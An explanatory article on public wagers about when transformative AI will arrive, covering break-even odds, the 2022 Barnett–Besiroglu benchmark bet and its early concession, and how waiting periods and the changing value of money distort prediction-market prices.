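# Bets on when transformative AI will arrive and what it will do

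## What is a bet on transformative AI, and why do people offer one?

A bet on transformative AI is an agreement between people who disagree about how soon artificial intelligence will change the world, or about what effects it will have. Each party stakes money, and the winner depends on whether a written condition is met by a deadline. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have made such bets in public. Most of these bets were made since 2017, and individual stakes have ranged from $100 to $200,000.

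Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who heard this definition imagined a smaller change, partly because the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much more modest. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The changes that followed the industrial revolution were far larger than any caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years is therefore predicting a much larger change than the internet brought.

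Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Authors define it differently, but they usually contrast it with transformative AI in the same way. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* explains that AGI refers to what a system can do, and transformative AI to the effects it has. The two could therefore arrive years apart.

A person's timelines are her probabilities for when either of these will arrive. For example, Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Timelines are "short" if they put a substantial probability on arrival within about ten years. In a bet, the short-timelines side wins if the AI event happens by the deadline, and otherwise the long-timelines side wins.

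### Stakes, odds and the break-even probability

Suppose A stakes $1 that some event will happen by a certain date, and B stakes $4 that it will not. A stake is what a party loses if she is wrong. The odds are the ratio of the two stakes, here 4:1.

Whether A should want this bet depends on her credence, meaning the probability she gives to the event. Call it p. She wins $4 with probability p and loses $1 with probability 1 − p, so her average gain is 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. That is positive whenever p is above 20%. If B's credence in the same event is q, his average gain is (1 − q) − 4q, or 1 − 5q, which is positive whenever q is below 20%. The figure of 20% is the break-even probability, at which a bettor expects neither gain nor loss. For any bet it equals the bettor's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes: for A, 1 / (1 + 4). (B's own calculation gives 4 / 5, an 80% chance that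 the event fails to happen, which is the same line seen from the other side.)

Two people whose credences fall on opposite sides of the line should both want the bet. If A believes 30% and B believes 10%, each expects to gain 50 cents. If A believes 21% and B believes 19%, each expects to gain 5 cents, so they will still bet even though they hardly disagree. Someone at 90% and someone at 25% disagree far more, but they can't use these stakes because both would want A's side. Equal stakes would work for them, because the line would then be at 50%, between their credences. With a credence of 30%, A thinks she will probably lose, but she bets because the payoff more than makes up for it.

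The stakes therefore determine which disagreement the bet is about. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the written terms of a wager whose first pair of bettors is the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, uses the 4:1 stakes of the example and gives the implied probability as 20%. Karnofsky has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in which he stands to win $5,000 or lose $1,000, so he breaks even at a probability of about 17%. The break-even probability is much higher in a December 2024 wager between the AI skeptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Brundage, who bet on short timelines, put up $20,000 against $2,000, so he needs to be about 91% sure to break even. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from these odds. Marcus's side is attractive to anyone who puts Brundage's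 chance of winning below about 91%, including many people who think Brundage will probably win.

A bet's break-even probability is harder to misread than its odds, because odds as usually quoted don't show which side has the larger stake. In the "4:1" growth bet it is the long-timelines side, while in the "10:1" bet between Marcus and Brundage it is the short-timelines side.

The calculation rests on three assumptions that matter later: a dollar is worth the same to the winner whatever the outcome, the time until payment can be ignored, and the loser pays.

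### What settles the bet

A bet's resolution criterion is the written condition that decides who wins. A judge cannot look up whether "a transition comparable to the industrial revolution" has happened, so bettors use a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for the thing they disagree about. They have used three kinds of proxy.

- A test of AI capability. In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven listed milestones by a set date, among them high scores on named benchmarks and a robot that reliably handles the dishes.
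- An economic statistic. Moll and MacAskill are betting on whether US real GDP per person will, by the end of 2033, stand at least 15% above the peak it had reached a year or more earlier.
- Human extinction. Caplan (2017) bet the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI outside human control will not have ended the world by January 1, 2030.

Some of these proxies track transformative AI more closely than others. A capability test can resolve early, possibly long before daily life changes. A growth statistic is closer to the definition but resolves late, and extinction is only one possible result of transformative AI. A person can consistently bet that AI will make rapid progress on capability tests and that economic growth will not speed up as quickly. Karnofsky expects AI to do something drastic but is undecided about the direction, so he tried to cover more outcomes with a single statistic.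 He wins if gross world product in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it.

### The case for offering a bet

People who expect AI to cause a sharp break in history have been arguing in print for years with people who doubt it. In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), a skeptic conceded that these arguments had persuaded neither side. An offer to bet puts a different kind of pressure on the other party.

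People offer bets partly to make a disagreement specific. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan sums up their disagreement as being about whether AI will resemble electricity, then dismisses his own summary as "vague poetry" and gives the literal wording of the bet. In a forum exchange titled *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, one writer argued that, on current trends, AI progress would amount to a 95-trillion-fold increase in the number of researchers over a decade. His critic asked for the lowest probability he would accept for economic growth above 10% in 2029. The original claim is hard to check, but an answer to the critic would be a probability for a dated event, which someone could bet against.

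*Betting*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where betting is common, makes this a rule. Someone offered a bet that looks profitable given her beliefs should either accept it or change her beliefs until it no longer does. The page allows exceptions, including doubt about whether the other side will pay.

The best-known argument for betting is that it costs a bullshitter more than an honest person, so willingness to bet is a signal of honest belief. The economist Alex Tabarrok made this argument in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), on the blog Marginal Revolution. Nate Silver, whose election model favored Barack Obama at between 3 and 4 to 1, had offered one of his critics a bet, and the public editor of the New York Times thought this improper. Tabarrok took the worry to be that a bettor acquires an interest in the result. He answered that a forecaster who bets at the odds his own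 model implies should be willing to take either side, and could even choose by coin toss. In the terms used above, Silver would be betting at his break-even odds, with no financial reason to hope for either candidate. Tabarrok proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary in this way, with the side chosen at random and hidden from him until after the election.

Suppose a pundit announces that an outcome is 80% likely but privately believes it is 55% likely. To bet on it at his announced odds, he must stake $4 to win $1, and by his private estimate the tax is an average loss of $1.25 per bet. He would lose nothing on average if he really believed 80%. The size of the tax depends on how far his public number is from his private one.

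It also depends on who picks the side, and Tabarrok's coin toss weakens his argument. If chance assigns the side, the pundit is as likely to get the side that favors him as the side that hurts him, so his average loss is zero however false his number is. The toss makes him disinterested but gives him little reason to be honest. The tax works when someone else can see the announced odds and choose which side to take. A public offer on AI timelines is close to this, because anyone who thinks the odds are wrong can accept it.

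In a later post, *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok added that a tax on bullshit should also reduce its supply, since people think more carefully before they speak when they might have to bet. He treats this as an empirical claim, and the theory alone does not establish it.

A bet works as a tax only if the stake is big enough to notice. When Caplan announced a bet involving $100 in 2017, one reader remarked that a sum so small next to a person's income over thirteen years was hardly a costly signal. That seems right for the early bets, but it is less true of the 2026 growth bet, in which Andrew Ho, another bettor on Moll's side, put up $200,000. Tabarrok reprinted the terms of that bet in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), recalled his old phrase, and judged that the disagreement was real and neither side was bullshitting. He added that he would side with Moll.

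Bets also leave a record. The offer Barnett and Besiroglu published in 2022 now opens with the dates on which each of them conceded. Offers that nobody accepts stay on record too. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe how Marcus's proposed AGI wager with Elon Musk grew to $500,000 as others added money, but Musk did not respond. Caplan thinks bets are a very good way to find out what people believe and who is right, but he worries that winners will use the record to shame losers. His "Bettor's Oath," quoted at Econlib (2013), is a promise not to do this, because someone who bet and lost has more honor than people who only talk.

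### Three difficulties peculiar to the subject

All of this would apply equally to a bet on an election. Bets on transformative AI have further troubles of their own.

Someone who bets on short timelines may win and have no use for the money. By the time the payment is due, AI could have killed the bettors or made everyone so rich that $1,000 doesn't matter to them. One reader asked Barnett and Besiroglu what he would gain by winning, since he doubted that any of them would still care about the bet afterwards. Skeptics almost entirely avoid this problem, because if they win, they collect in an ordinary world where money is still useful. A partial remedy for extinction bets, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), is for the optimist to pay the pessimist in advance.

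These bets can take many years to settle. Moll and MacAskill's may not settle until early 2034, and Caplan and Karnofsky's may not settle until the end of 2044. Money set aside for a bet could be earning a return elsewhere, so a bettor needs more than a slight edge to make up for the lost return. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* calculates this cost for Long Bets, a public registry that requires equal stakes and invests them cautiously. If the stock market returns 7% a year and the registry's fund returns 3%, even a bettor who is certain to win would do better with an index fund if the bet lasts more than about 18 years. Bettors can also die, fall out or forget before the bet settles.

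People also disagree about what would count. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a model in 2023, critics largely accepted the account of what the model did but disputed whether it was general intelligence. More capable systems have not ended the argument. OpenAI announced "the AGI era" with its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, and Information Age covered it under the headline *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick uses a narrow definition, limited to work done on a computer, and still calls a newer Anthropic model only "almost" AGI. Transformative AI is no easier to define. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial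 revolution" would consist of.

Barnett's own timelines show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of definition. After two years of rapid progress, his median date was 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams and 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition. With a 2030 deadline, he would take opposite sides of bets on the two, and he found it "really damn hard" to come up with good concrete terms for either view.

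## What happened to the benchmark bet offered in 2022?

In April 2022 a LessWrong contributor estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. The post, now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), cited that week's research, including Google's announcement of its PaLM language model. The contributor called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, to start persuading AI researchers to accept limits on computing power. The contributor soon withdrew that call as rash but stood by the probability.

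Barnett and Besiroglu had replied before the retraction. They considered the claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones.

| Milestone | What would count |
|---|---|
| MMLU | A model averages above 80% on every subject in a large multiple-choice exam |
| Training run | A lab trains one model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices |
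| MATH | A model scores above 90% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems, without a calculator or code |
| APPS | A model's first answer passes every test case on more than 80% of a set of competition-level programming problems |
| Olympiad | An AI shows it can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), on questions absent from its training data |
| Dishes | A robot loads and unloads an ordinary dishwasher and stacks the dishes, with errors in under 1% of tests and in less than 120% of the average human time |
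| Tesla | Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting mistakes that a human driver prevented |

The terms excluded any benchmark score that broke the original rules or came from a model trained on the test questions. The authors would lose the bet if at least two milestones were met.

The offer had two versions. One ran to January 1, 2026 at even odds, and the other to January 1, 2030 at 3:1 in the authors' favor. They also offered to split the wait into a series of two-year contracts. Tomás B., a forum member, took the 2026 version at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, staking $1,500 against the authors' $500.

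Those two bets used up the $1,000, so the number of takers is weak evidence about how many people would have bet. At least one other reader had wanted to bet and asked if he was too late, and another had agreed to the 2030 terms in a comment, but the authors never finalized a bet with him. A reader later remarked on how few people had accepted, given how many forum members professed short timelines, and wondered whether they believed what they said.

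### Why Barnett took a bet he expected to lose

When he announced the two bets, Barnett said he thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 one, but he took it because he expected to profit on average at those stakes. His side was risking $500 to win $1,500, so it needed a 25% chance of winning to break even (500 / 2,000). Barnett didn't publish an exact probability, but if he gave himself a 40% chance of winning, for example, his side's average gain would be $300 (0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500).

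To expect to break even, Helm-Burger had to believe there was at least a 75% chance that two or more milestones would be met by 2030. For Tomás B., the threshold was 50%, within a period four years shorter.

The phrase "no more than one of seven" made the authors' side riskier than it may look. If each milestone had a 25% chance of being met by the deadline and the seven were independent, the chance of at least two being met would be just over 55%. The authors would then be more likely to lose than win a bet at even odds, even though they thought each milestone unlikely. If the milestones were always met or missed together, the chance would be only 25%. The real chance was probably in between, since a better language model tends to raise several of these scores at once but does little to help a robot work in a kitchen.

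Forecasts in the comments varied widely. One reader, who said he worked with smart robots, predicted that the MMLU, MATH, APPS, olympiad and dishes milestones would all still be unmet in 2030, but he declined to bet money on it. Another thought all seven milestones would be met by 2024.

### Did the odds contradict the claim?

Several readers objected that the bet was not a reply to the post. The post put the probability of dangerous AI at "more than 30%", and someone who believes 30% can consistently refuse a bet that requires 75%. Someone could also take the authors' side of the 2030 bet while thinking it more likely than not that two milestones would be reached.

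Barnett answered that the milestones "fall well short of AGI," so anyone who gave 30% to dangerous AI should give a much higher probability to two of the seven being met. He offered even odds for 2026 to anyone who disliked the 3:1 odds. The main critic agreed that his probability for the milestones should be higher, but saw no reason for it to be as high as 70%.

They disagreed about how likely the milestones were if dangerous AI did not arrive. If Barnett was right that dangerous AI would certainly bring at least two milestones, a person who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance reaches 75% for the milestones only if she also gives them at least a 64% chance in the worlds without dangerous AI (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75). With a 50% chance in those worlds, her total would be 65%, which is too low for the 2030 bet. Nothing in the post committed its author to the 64% figure.

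The even-odds version had a different problem. Three to seven years from April 2022 is April 2025 to April 2029, so the 2026 deadline arrived less than nine months into a four-year window. Someone who believed the post could expect most of the danger to come later. To take the bet, she would also have to think the milestones would arrive well before the danger, which is plausible, but again the post did not say so. The critics seem right that the offer tested a view about benchmarks that many people with short timelines happened to hold, rather than the 30%.

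Readers also questioned whether dangerous AI would meet the milestones. Barnett said he would be "genuinely baffled" by someone who thought AGI was imminent while AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematical word problems. One reader replied that an AGI could rule every country on earth without being able to do the dishes. The original post's author suggested this might happen if an AI became extremely good at writing software but understood the physical world little better than AI did in 2022. Of the seven milestones, the author thought only MMLU and APPS were likely to be met in that scenario, though the two mathematics milestones also seemed plausible. Since two milestones were enough to settle the bet, the disagreement over robots and cars mattered less to the bet than to the wider argument about AI.

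Other readers complained that the post gave no reasons for long timelines and that its popularity might lead people to treat it as an argument. Barnett conceded that the original post deserved a fuller answer, but he objected to requiring an essay with every bet because he thought far fewer people would then offer bets. Some also said that anyone willing to bet at only even odds on such milestones by 2026 must have short timelines. Barnett replied that AI had been passing benchmarks since 2012, and that he saw a huge gap between good scores and a transformed economy.

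### Conceding before the deadline

The bet began to go wrong within three months. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored above 50% on MATH. The previous best was 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems and read them for the first time, having relied on other people's descriptions and hand-picked examples. He found that many were routine exercises. He also learned that the 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so it was weak evidence of what larger models could already do.

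Barnett now put his chance of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These are the break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate both bets had an expected value of zero. He insisted that he had mainly learned that MATH was easy, and that his median date for AGI had moved by only a few years. One of his counterparties thought it should have moved more, because if older models had hidden abilities, that was also evidence about AI. The counterparty offered to replace MATH with something harder and bet again at the same odds. Barnett declined, saying he had been careless the first time and did not want to do the research needed to choose a good replacement.

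By November 2022 he expected to lose. In early 2023 he published a retrospective that went through the milestones one at a time. His verdict on his own work was harsh:

- On MMLU, random guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. (A reader thought he was now underrating the test, since average human raters scored only about 35%.)
- The computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months. Another three and a half years of that would multiply it by 128. At constant prices, a run costing $8 million would grow into one costing $1 billion.
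- He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed no sophisticated mathematical intuition.
- DeepMind's paper on its AlphaCode system had revealed that a program could pass all of an APPS problem's test cases and still be wrong.
- He had relied on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for the difficulty of an olympiad gold, and Christiano may have exaggerated it.
- Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the Tesla milestone was a lower bar than he had imagined.

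Barnett wrote that he still suspected he and Besiroglu had been fundamentally right about the dishwashing robot, the only one of their predictions that held up. He was surprised that more people hadn't bet against him, since anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen how poor the predictions were.

Barnett had still not lost the bet after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, although readers began to say he had. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% on each of 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that it had achieved this. When Britain announced £900 million for a supercomputer, a reader suggested that this might meet the $1 billion condition. Barnett replied that the condition referred to the cost of training one model, not the price of a machine. He added that he was thinking of paying anyway, because he did not look forward to years of people declaring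 victory early.

He conceded on March 16 because he thought he would very probably lose, thought a win would probably rest on a technicality, and preferred to settle the matter at once. He did not ask Besiroglu to do the same, and Besiroglu did not concede until December 23, 2023. One of the winners accepted the early settlement on the condition that he could return the money if he unexpectedly lost the bet. The winner promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research, and later recorded that both men had paid.

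The parties settled the bet based on a forecast. When Barnett conceded, nobody had shown that even one milestone had been reached, let alone two. The 2026 deadline was almost three years away and the 2030 deadline almost seven.

### Where the milestones stand

The olympiad provides the best-documented evidence on whether the concessions were correct. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points. It worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' four-and-a-half-hour limit. The year before, Google's systems had needed two to three days of computation and experts to translate the problems into a formal language, and reached only the silver standard. IMO coordinators graded the 2025 answers as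 they would a student's, but did not validate the system that produced them. OpenAI announced a gold-level result on the same problems without entering the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

Barnett and Besiroglu took their olympiad test from Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), which recorded his disagreement with Yudkowsky over the same event. They did not require the model to be open-source. In the comments on Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that the test was whether an AI built before the olympiad could win gold. The market resolved yes and Christiano confirmed the result, so it is hard to argue that this milestone was missed.

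The gold medal may be weaker evidence of progress in 2025 than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. With different problems, the same models might have missed gold, or the medal might have been stronger evidence of progress. This doesn't affect the bet, because its terms required a gold medal, not a new ability.

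If the authors lose on one milestone, they need to lose on only one more to lose the bet, and MATH is the obvious candidate. A model that can win olympiad gold should have no trouble with problems that Barnett found mostly routine. However, the terms would disqualify a score if the problems had leaked into training data, and in 2024 a reader posted evidence that MATH problems had. Another reader was unconvinced because the test for leakage involved changing the numbers in the problems, which can make a problem harder for anyone. Even if leakage inflated some published scores, it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since models also do well on new olympiad questions.

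It is less certain that the MMLU and APPS milestones were met on the terms as written, although one reader who looked back after three years counted all the benchmark milestones as met. The MMLU milestone depends on the score in the weakest subject, which even a high average doesn't show. The APPS milestone requires someone to run the test and publish the result. Barnett had said that one of the few ways he might still win was if researchers stopped reporting scores on the benchmarks he had picked. The training-run milestone requires a credible estimate of what one run cost. Neither side had any reason to produce one after the concessions, and the milestone's status is unclear.

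The same reader noted that neither the dishwashing robot milestone nor the Tesla milestone had been met, and there is no clear sign that either has been since. Both require evidence that companies may never publish, even if the machines are good enough. A robot maker would have to publish its failure rate and the time taken over at least ten dishes. Tesla would have to release its own error statistics, including the errors that drivers corrected.

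The olympiad and MATH results together would very probably have won Tomás B. his bet by July 2025, about five months before the deadline, and Helm-Burger would then have won on the same evidence. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had long expected this. In February 2025 the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* put their chance at 8%. The market on the 2030 version had stood at 1.9% the previous September.

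### What the loss showed

Barnett wrote in a comment on Manifold that he lost because his timelines had been too long and because he had not thought carefully about the milestones, which past trends already predicted would be reached. The loss alone can't show how much each mistake contributed, because someone with well-founded long timelines would also have lost this bet if he had chosen the same benchmarks without reading them.

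His timelines did shorten over about two years. His median for AI that excels at college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that transforms the human condition moved from around 2070 to 2047, which cut the expected wait from nearly 50 years to about 24.

Most of that second change seems to have come from something other than the bet. Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), published in December, gives six reasons for it and doesn't include the bet. Using ChatGPT had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier for language models than he had thought. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037. He had underestimated the returns to scale and how quickly companies might raise their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion. He also gave more weight to AI speeding up AI research, noticed that almost everyone else was moving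 toward shorter timelines, and now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

One critic told Barnett that this was still not enough. The critic saw the bet as a test of the original post's hypothesis, which slow progress would have refuted. Since progress was fast, the critic argued, Barnett should now believe the hypothesis and expect AGI between 2025 and 2029.

This doesn't follow. Passing a test makes a hypothesis more likely, but how much more likely depends on how often the test would have come out the same way if the hypothesis were false. Someone might give the post's claim a 10% chance and be certain that two milestones will be reached if it is true. If she thinks they have a 40% chance of being reached otherwise, she gives them 46% overall and can reasonably take Barnett's side of the even-odds bet. When the milestones are reached, her credence in the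 claim should rise to about 22%, so she should still think it is probably false. If she had thought the milestones had a 90% chance of being reached anyway, her credence should rise only to 11%.

The example supports a milder version of the criticism. When Barnett made the bet, his view was closer to the 40% case, and someone with that view should have changed their mind a good deal after losing. His retrospective puts him closer to the 90% case. Deciding after a loss that the test was easy is a convenient reason to change one's mind less, so readers had reason for some suspicion. But Barnett's reasons could be checked, and they mostly predated the result. The GPT-2 baseline, the routine problems in MATH and the growth trend in computing could all be found in April 2022.

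Barnett and the critic were also talking about different events. The post was about dangerous capability. The 2047 date was for the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or for something of comparable significance, and *Updating my AI timelines* says that AI could be highly competent, general and dangerous well before that. Without delays, Barnett's median forecast was 2037. He added ten years to allow for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and the chance that his whole approach was wrong. A commenter argued that regulation would delay the wide use of AI much more than it would delay the arrival of AI that could cause a catastrophe. Barnett thought controls on computer chips could delay both, and put the chance of very severe controls above 10%. If the commenter was right, the 2047 date had little bearing on the danger the post described, and Barnett needed to give readers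 a separate date for dangerous AI even if he rejected the critic's conclusion.

Christiano avoided much of this argument in his own disagreement with Yudkowsky by writing down beforehand what he would conclude. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. If it happened, Christiano expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He also said that a silver or bronze medal would not change his mind, and that the result would have little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. Barnett and Besiroglu included no such figures in their offer, so the argument about how much they should change their views began only once they were losing.

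## How do the wait and the changing value of money alter fair odds?

Helm-Burger needed a 75% chance of winning to break even on the 2030 benchmark bet, if we ignore the wait of nearly eight years and assume that a dollar is worth the same to him whether he wins or loses. Accounting for either the wait or the change in a dollar's value can move that break-even chance by ten percentage points or more.

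### The cost of locking money up

At 4% interest, a dollar grows to about $1.32 in seven years, so a promise of $1 in seven years is worth about 76 cents today (1 / 1.04^7), even if the payment is certain.

This discount can make a market price misleading. Prediction markets typically sell contracts in pairs. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, and the two buyers together put up the dollar that one of them will collect. Suppose every serious trader is certain that an event won't happen in the next seven years. They expect a "no" contract to pay $1 at the end of that time, but if they can earn 4% a year elsewhere, they won't pay more than 76 cents for it now. If a few enthusiasts pay 24 cents for "yes," nobody has a financial reason to bet against them, and the market shows a 24% chance of the event even though almost nobody expects it.

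Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived a general rule for when a bet is worth the wait. Let c be the price of "yes," p a trader's credence in "yes," and b what a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to by the time the contract pays. If the locked money earns no interest, "yes" is worth buying only when p is above c × b, and "no" only when 1 − p is above (1 − c) × b. A trader whose credence falls between these limits does best not to bet, even if she is sure the price is wrong.

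The same rule applies to a private bet if both sides hand their stakes to a third party who pays no interest. If the short-timelines side stakes $1,500 against $500, the price is 0.75. Over seven years at 4%, that side would need a credence above 98.7%, and the long-timelines side would need one below 67%. Two people with credences of 95% and 70% would not bet at these stakes, although they fall on opposite sides of 75%. The range in which neither side would bet extends 24 points above 75% but only 8 below it, because the party with the larger stake gives up more interest. In a market, the lost interest drives away backers of the likelier outcome faster than their opponents, so prices move toward 50%.

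Most private bets on AI avoid this cost because both parties keep their money until the end. Barnett and Besiroglu, for example, paid only after they had conceded. When the winner's gain and the loser's loss fall on the same date, discounting reduces both by the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 75%. But the parties take on the risk that the loser will be unwilling or unable to pay years later.

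### How large is the distortion in real markets?

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on Intrade, a real-money exchange, by comparing prices with outcomes in 1,787 markets. Together these markets had attracted more than 500,000 trades, and nearly all the markets were open for over a month. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. Prices were too close to 50 cents, and the error was larger when more than 100 days remained.

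The wait probably explains only part of the mispricing. Prices in political markets were much less accurate than in the others. Events priced at 20 cents happened 10.9% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 92.8% of the time. The difference remained after Page and Clemen accounted for the time left, and they could only guess at its cause. They also tested a simple trading rule on the later half of their data, buying everything priced above 50 cents and selling everything below. It earned 9.55% on average, but the profit disappeared for a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year. That rate is high, but perhaps not for a gambler who wants the money back for the next bet.

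Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias persisted. Page and Clemen suggest that successful traders lose more than bank interest when their money is tied up. Someone who makes 2% on each trade can earn over 10% by using the same money for five trades.

The two largest prediction markets have since begun paying interest on open positions, Kalshi in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. By early 2026, no market that ran for more than a year and a half under the new policies had resolved, so Maresca (2026) simulated markets instead in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Each had ten traders, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each trader started with $10,000 and a private sample of 200 draws as evidence of the true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. After ten rounds of trading, the traders could put their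 remaining cash into a safe asset or a risky one. Maresca varied the wait (four days or two years) and whether positions earned interest, and ran 100 markets under each of the four conditions.

Without interest, extending the wait from four days to two years raised the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points, from about 2 to nearly 3. Interest removed about 83% of that increase. The wait had a far larger effect on participation. Traders ended with 74.9% of their wealth invested in the four-day markets but only 16.9% in the two-year markets without interest. With interest, the two-year share rose to 61.6%.

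Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, since a theoretical model had predicted an error of about 6 points. But real traders may not do so well. If the true probability is 5% and "yes" sells for about 8 cents, a buyer of "no" pays 92 cents for something worth 95 cents on average. The buyer earns about 3% over two years, when the safe asset in the simulation paid 8%. Some simulated traders must have accepted roughly this kind of trade to keep prices as accurate as they were. Maresca had also dropped cautious traders, whom a long wait deters most, from the design because they rarely entered the market.

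Real prices suggest a larger discount. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months "no" traded at around 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, note that a buyer would earn roughly 4.2% by waiting for the dollar, about what a savings account might pay, so the price is compatible with complete certainty. They treat every price as the true probability multiplied by a discount for the wait, which they estimated from Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. From the highest prices at each length of time before settlement, they inferred that traders wanted an average return of 3.06% to 6.89% a year, depending on how strictly they selected those prices.

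In the raw data, near-certain contracts were underpriced by about 1.7 cents more for every additional 100 days to settlement. Correcting prices for the estimated discount cut this increase by 48% to 88%. However, Gebele and Matthes excluded markets in which the favored side later collapsed. The favored side has more time to collapse in a longer contract, so the exclusion may have created part of the increase. They acknowledge that any real doubt about the outcome left in the prices would inflate their estimate of the discount.

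If traders wanted the same returns over seven years, a "no" contract on an impossible event would sell for between 63 and 81 cents. This extrapolates the estimates well beyond the waiting periods they were based on, but it suggests that the 24-cent example is realistic for a market that pays no interest. By Page and Clemen's rule, a trader who puts the probability anywhere from 0% to about 32% has no reason to trade at that price. A reader can therefore learn very little about traders' beliefs from a 24% price on a seven-year AI market of this kind.

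### When a dollar is worth less to the winner

Interest can compensate for a wait, but it doesn't help a bettor whose money changes value with the result. Let m be the value of a dollar won after transformative AI, compared with a dollar lost in a world without it. If the short-timelines side's credence is p, her average gain becomes p × m × (other stake) − (1 − p) × (own stake), which is positive when

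p / (1 − p) > (own stake) / (m × other stake).

If she stakes $1,500 against $500 and m = 1, the right-hand side is 3, so she needs a 75% chance of winning to break even. If m = 0.5, it is 6, and she needs about 86%.

| Value of a dollar after transformative AI (m) | Threshold when risking $1,500 to win $500 | Threshold at even stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 67% |
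| 0.1 | 97% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 99% |

A bettor who expects AI to make her rich should set m below 1. If she expects to be dead, m is zero and no stake is large enough to make the bet worthwhile. People who want money mainly to influence how AI turns out may also have a low m. If the decisions that matter come before the payment, the money will arrive too late for that purpose, even if they are alive and comfortable.

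But m can also be above 1. A programmer who would lose her job to AI might need $500 far more in that world than in this one. For her the bet works as insurance, and at m = 2 a credence of just over 60% is enough for her to take the $1,500 side. She might even bet with someone who agrees with her about AI. Suppose that she and an investor in AI companies both put transformative AI at 30%, with m = 2 for her and m = 0.5 for him. If she stakes $1 against his $2, then after weighting by m, she gains 50 cents on average and he gains 40.

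A low m is easy to deal with if both parties agree on it. If both put m at 0.5, the long-timelines side can double his stake from $500 to $1,000, and the line returns to 75%. It is harder when they disagree about m. A believer might give transformative AI a 50% chance and expect money to be worth a tenth as much afterwards, while a skeptic gives it a 10% chance and expects money to keep its value. The believer then wants at least $10 for every dollar she risks, but the skeptic will put up at most $9. No stakes suit them both, even though their probabilities are 40 points apart.

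### Grilo's $10,000 offer

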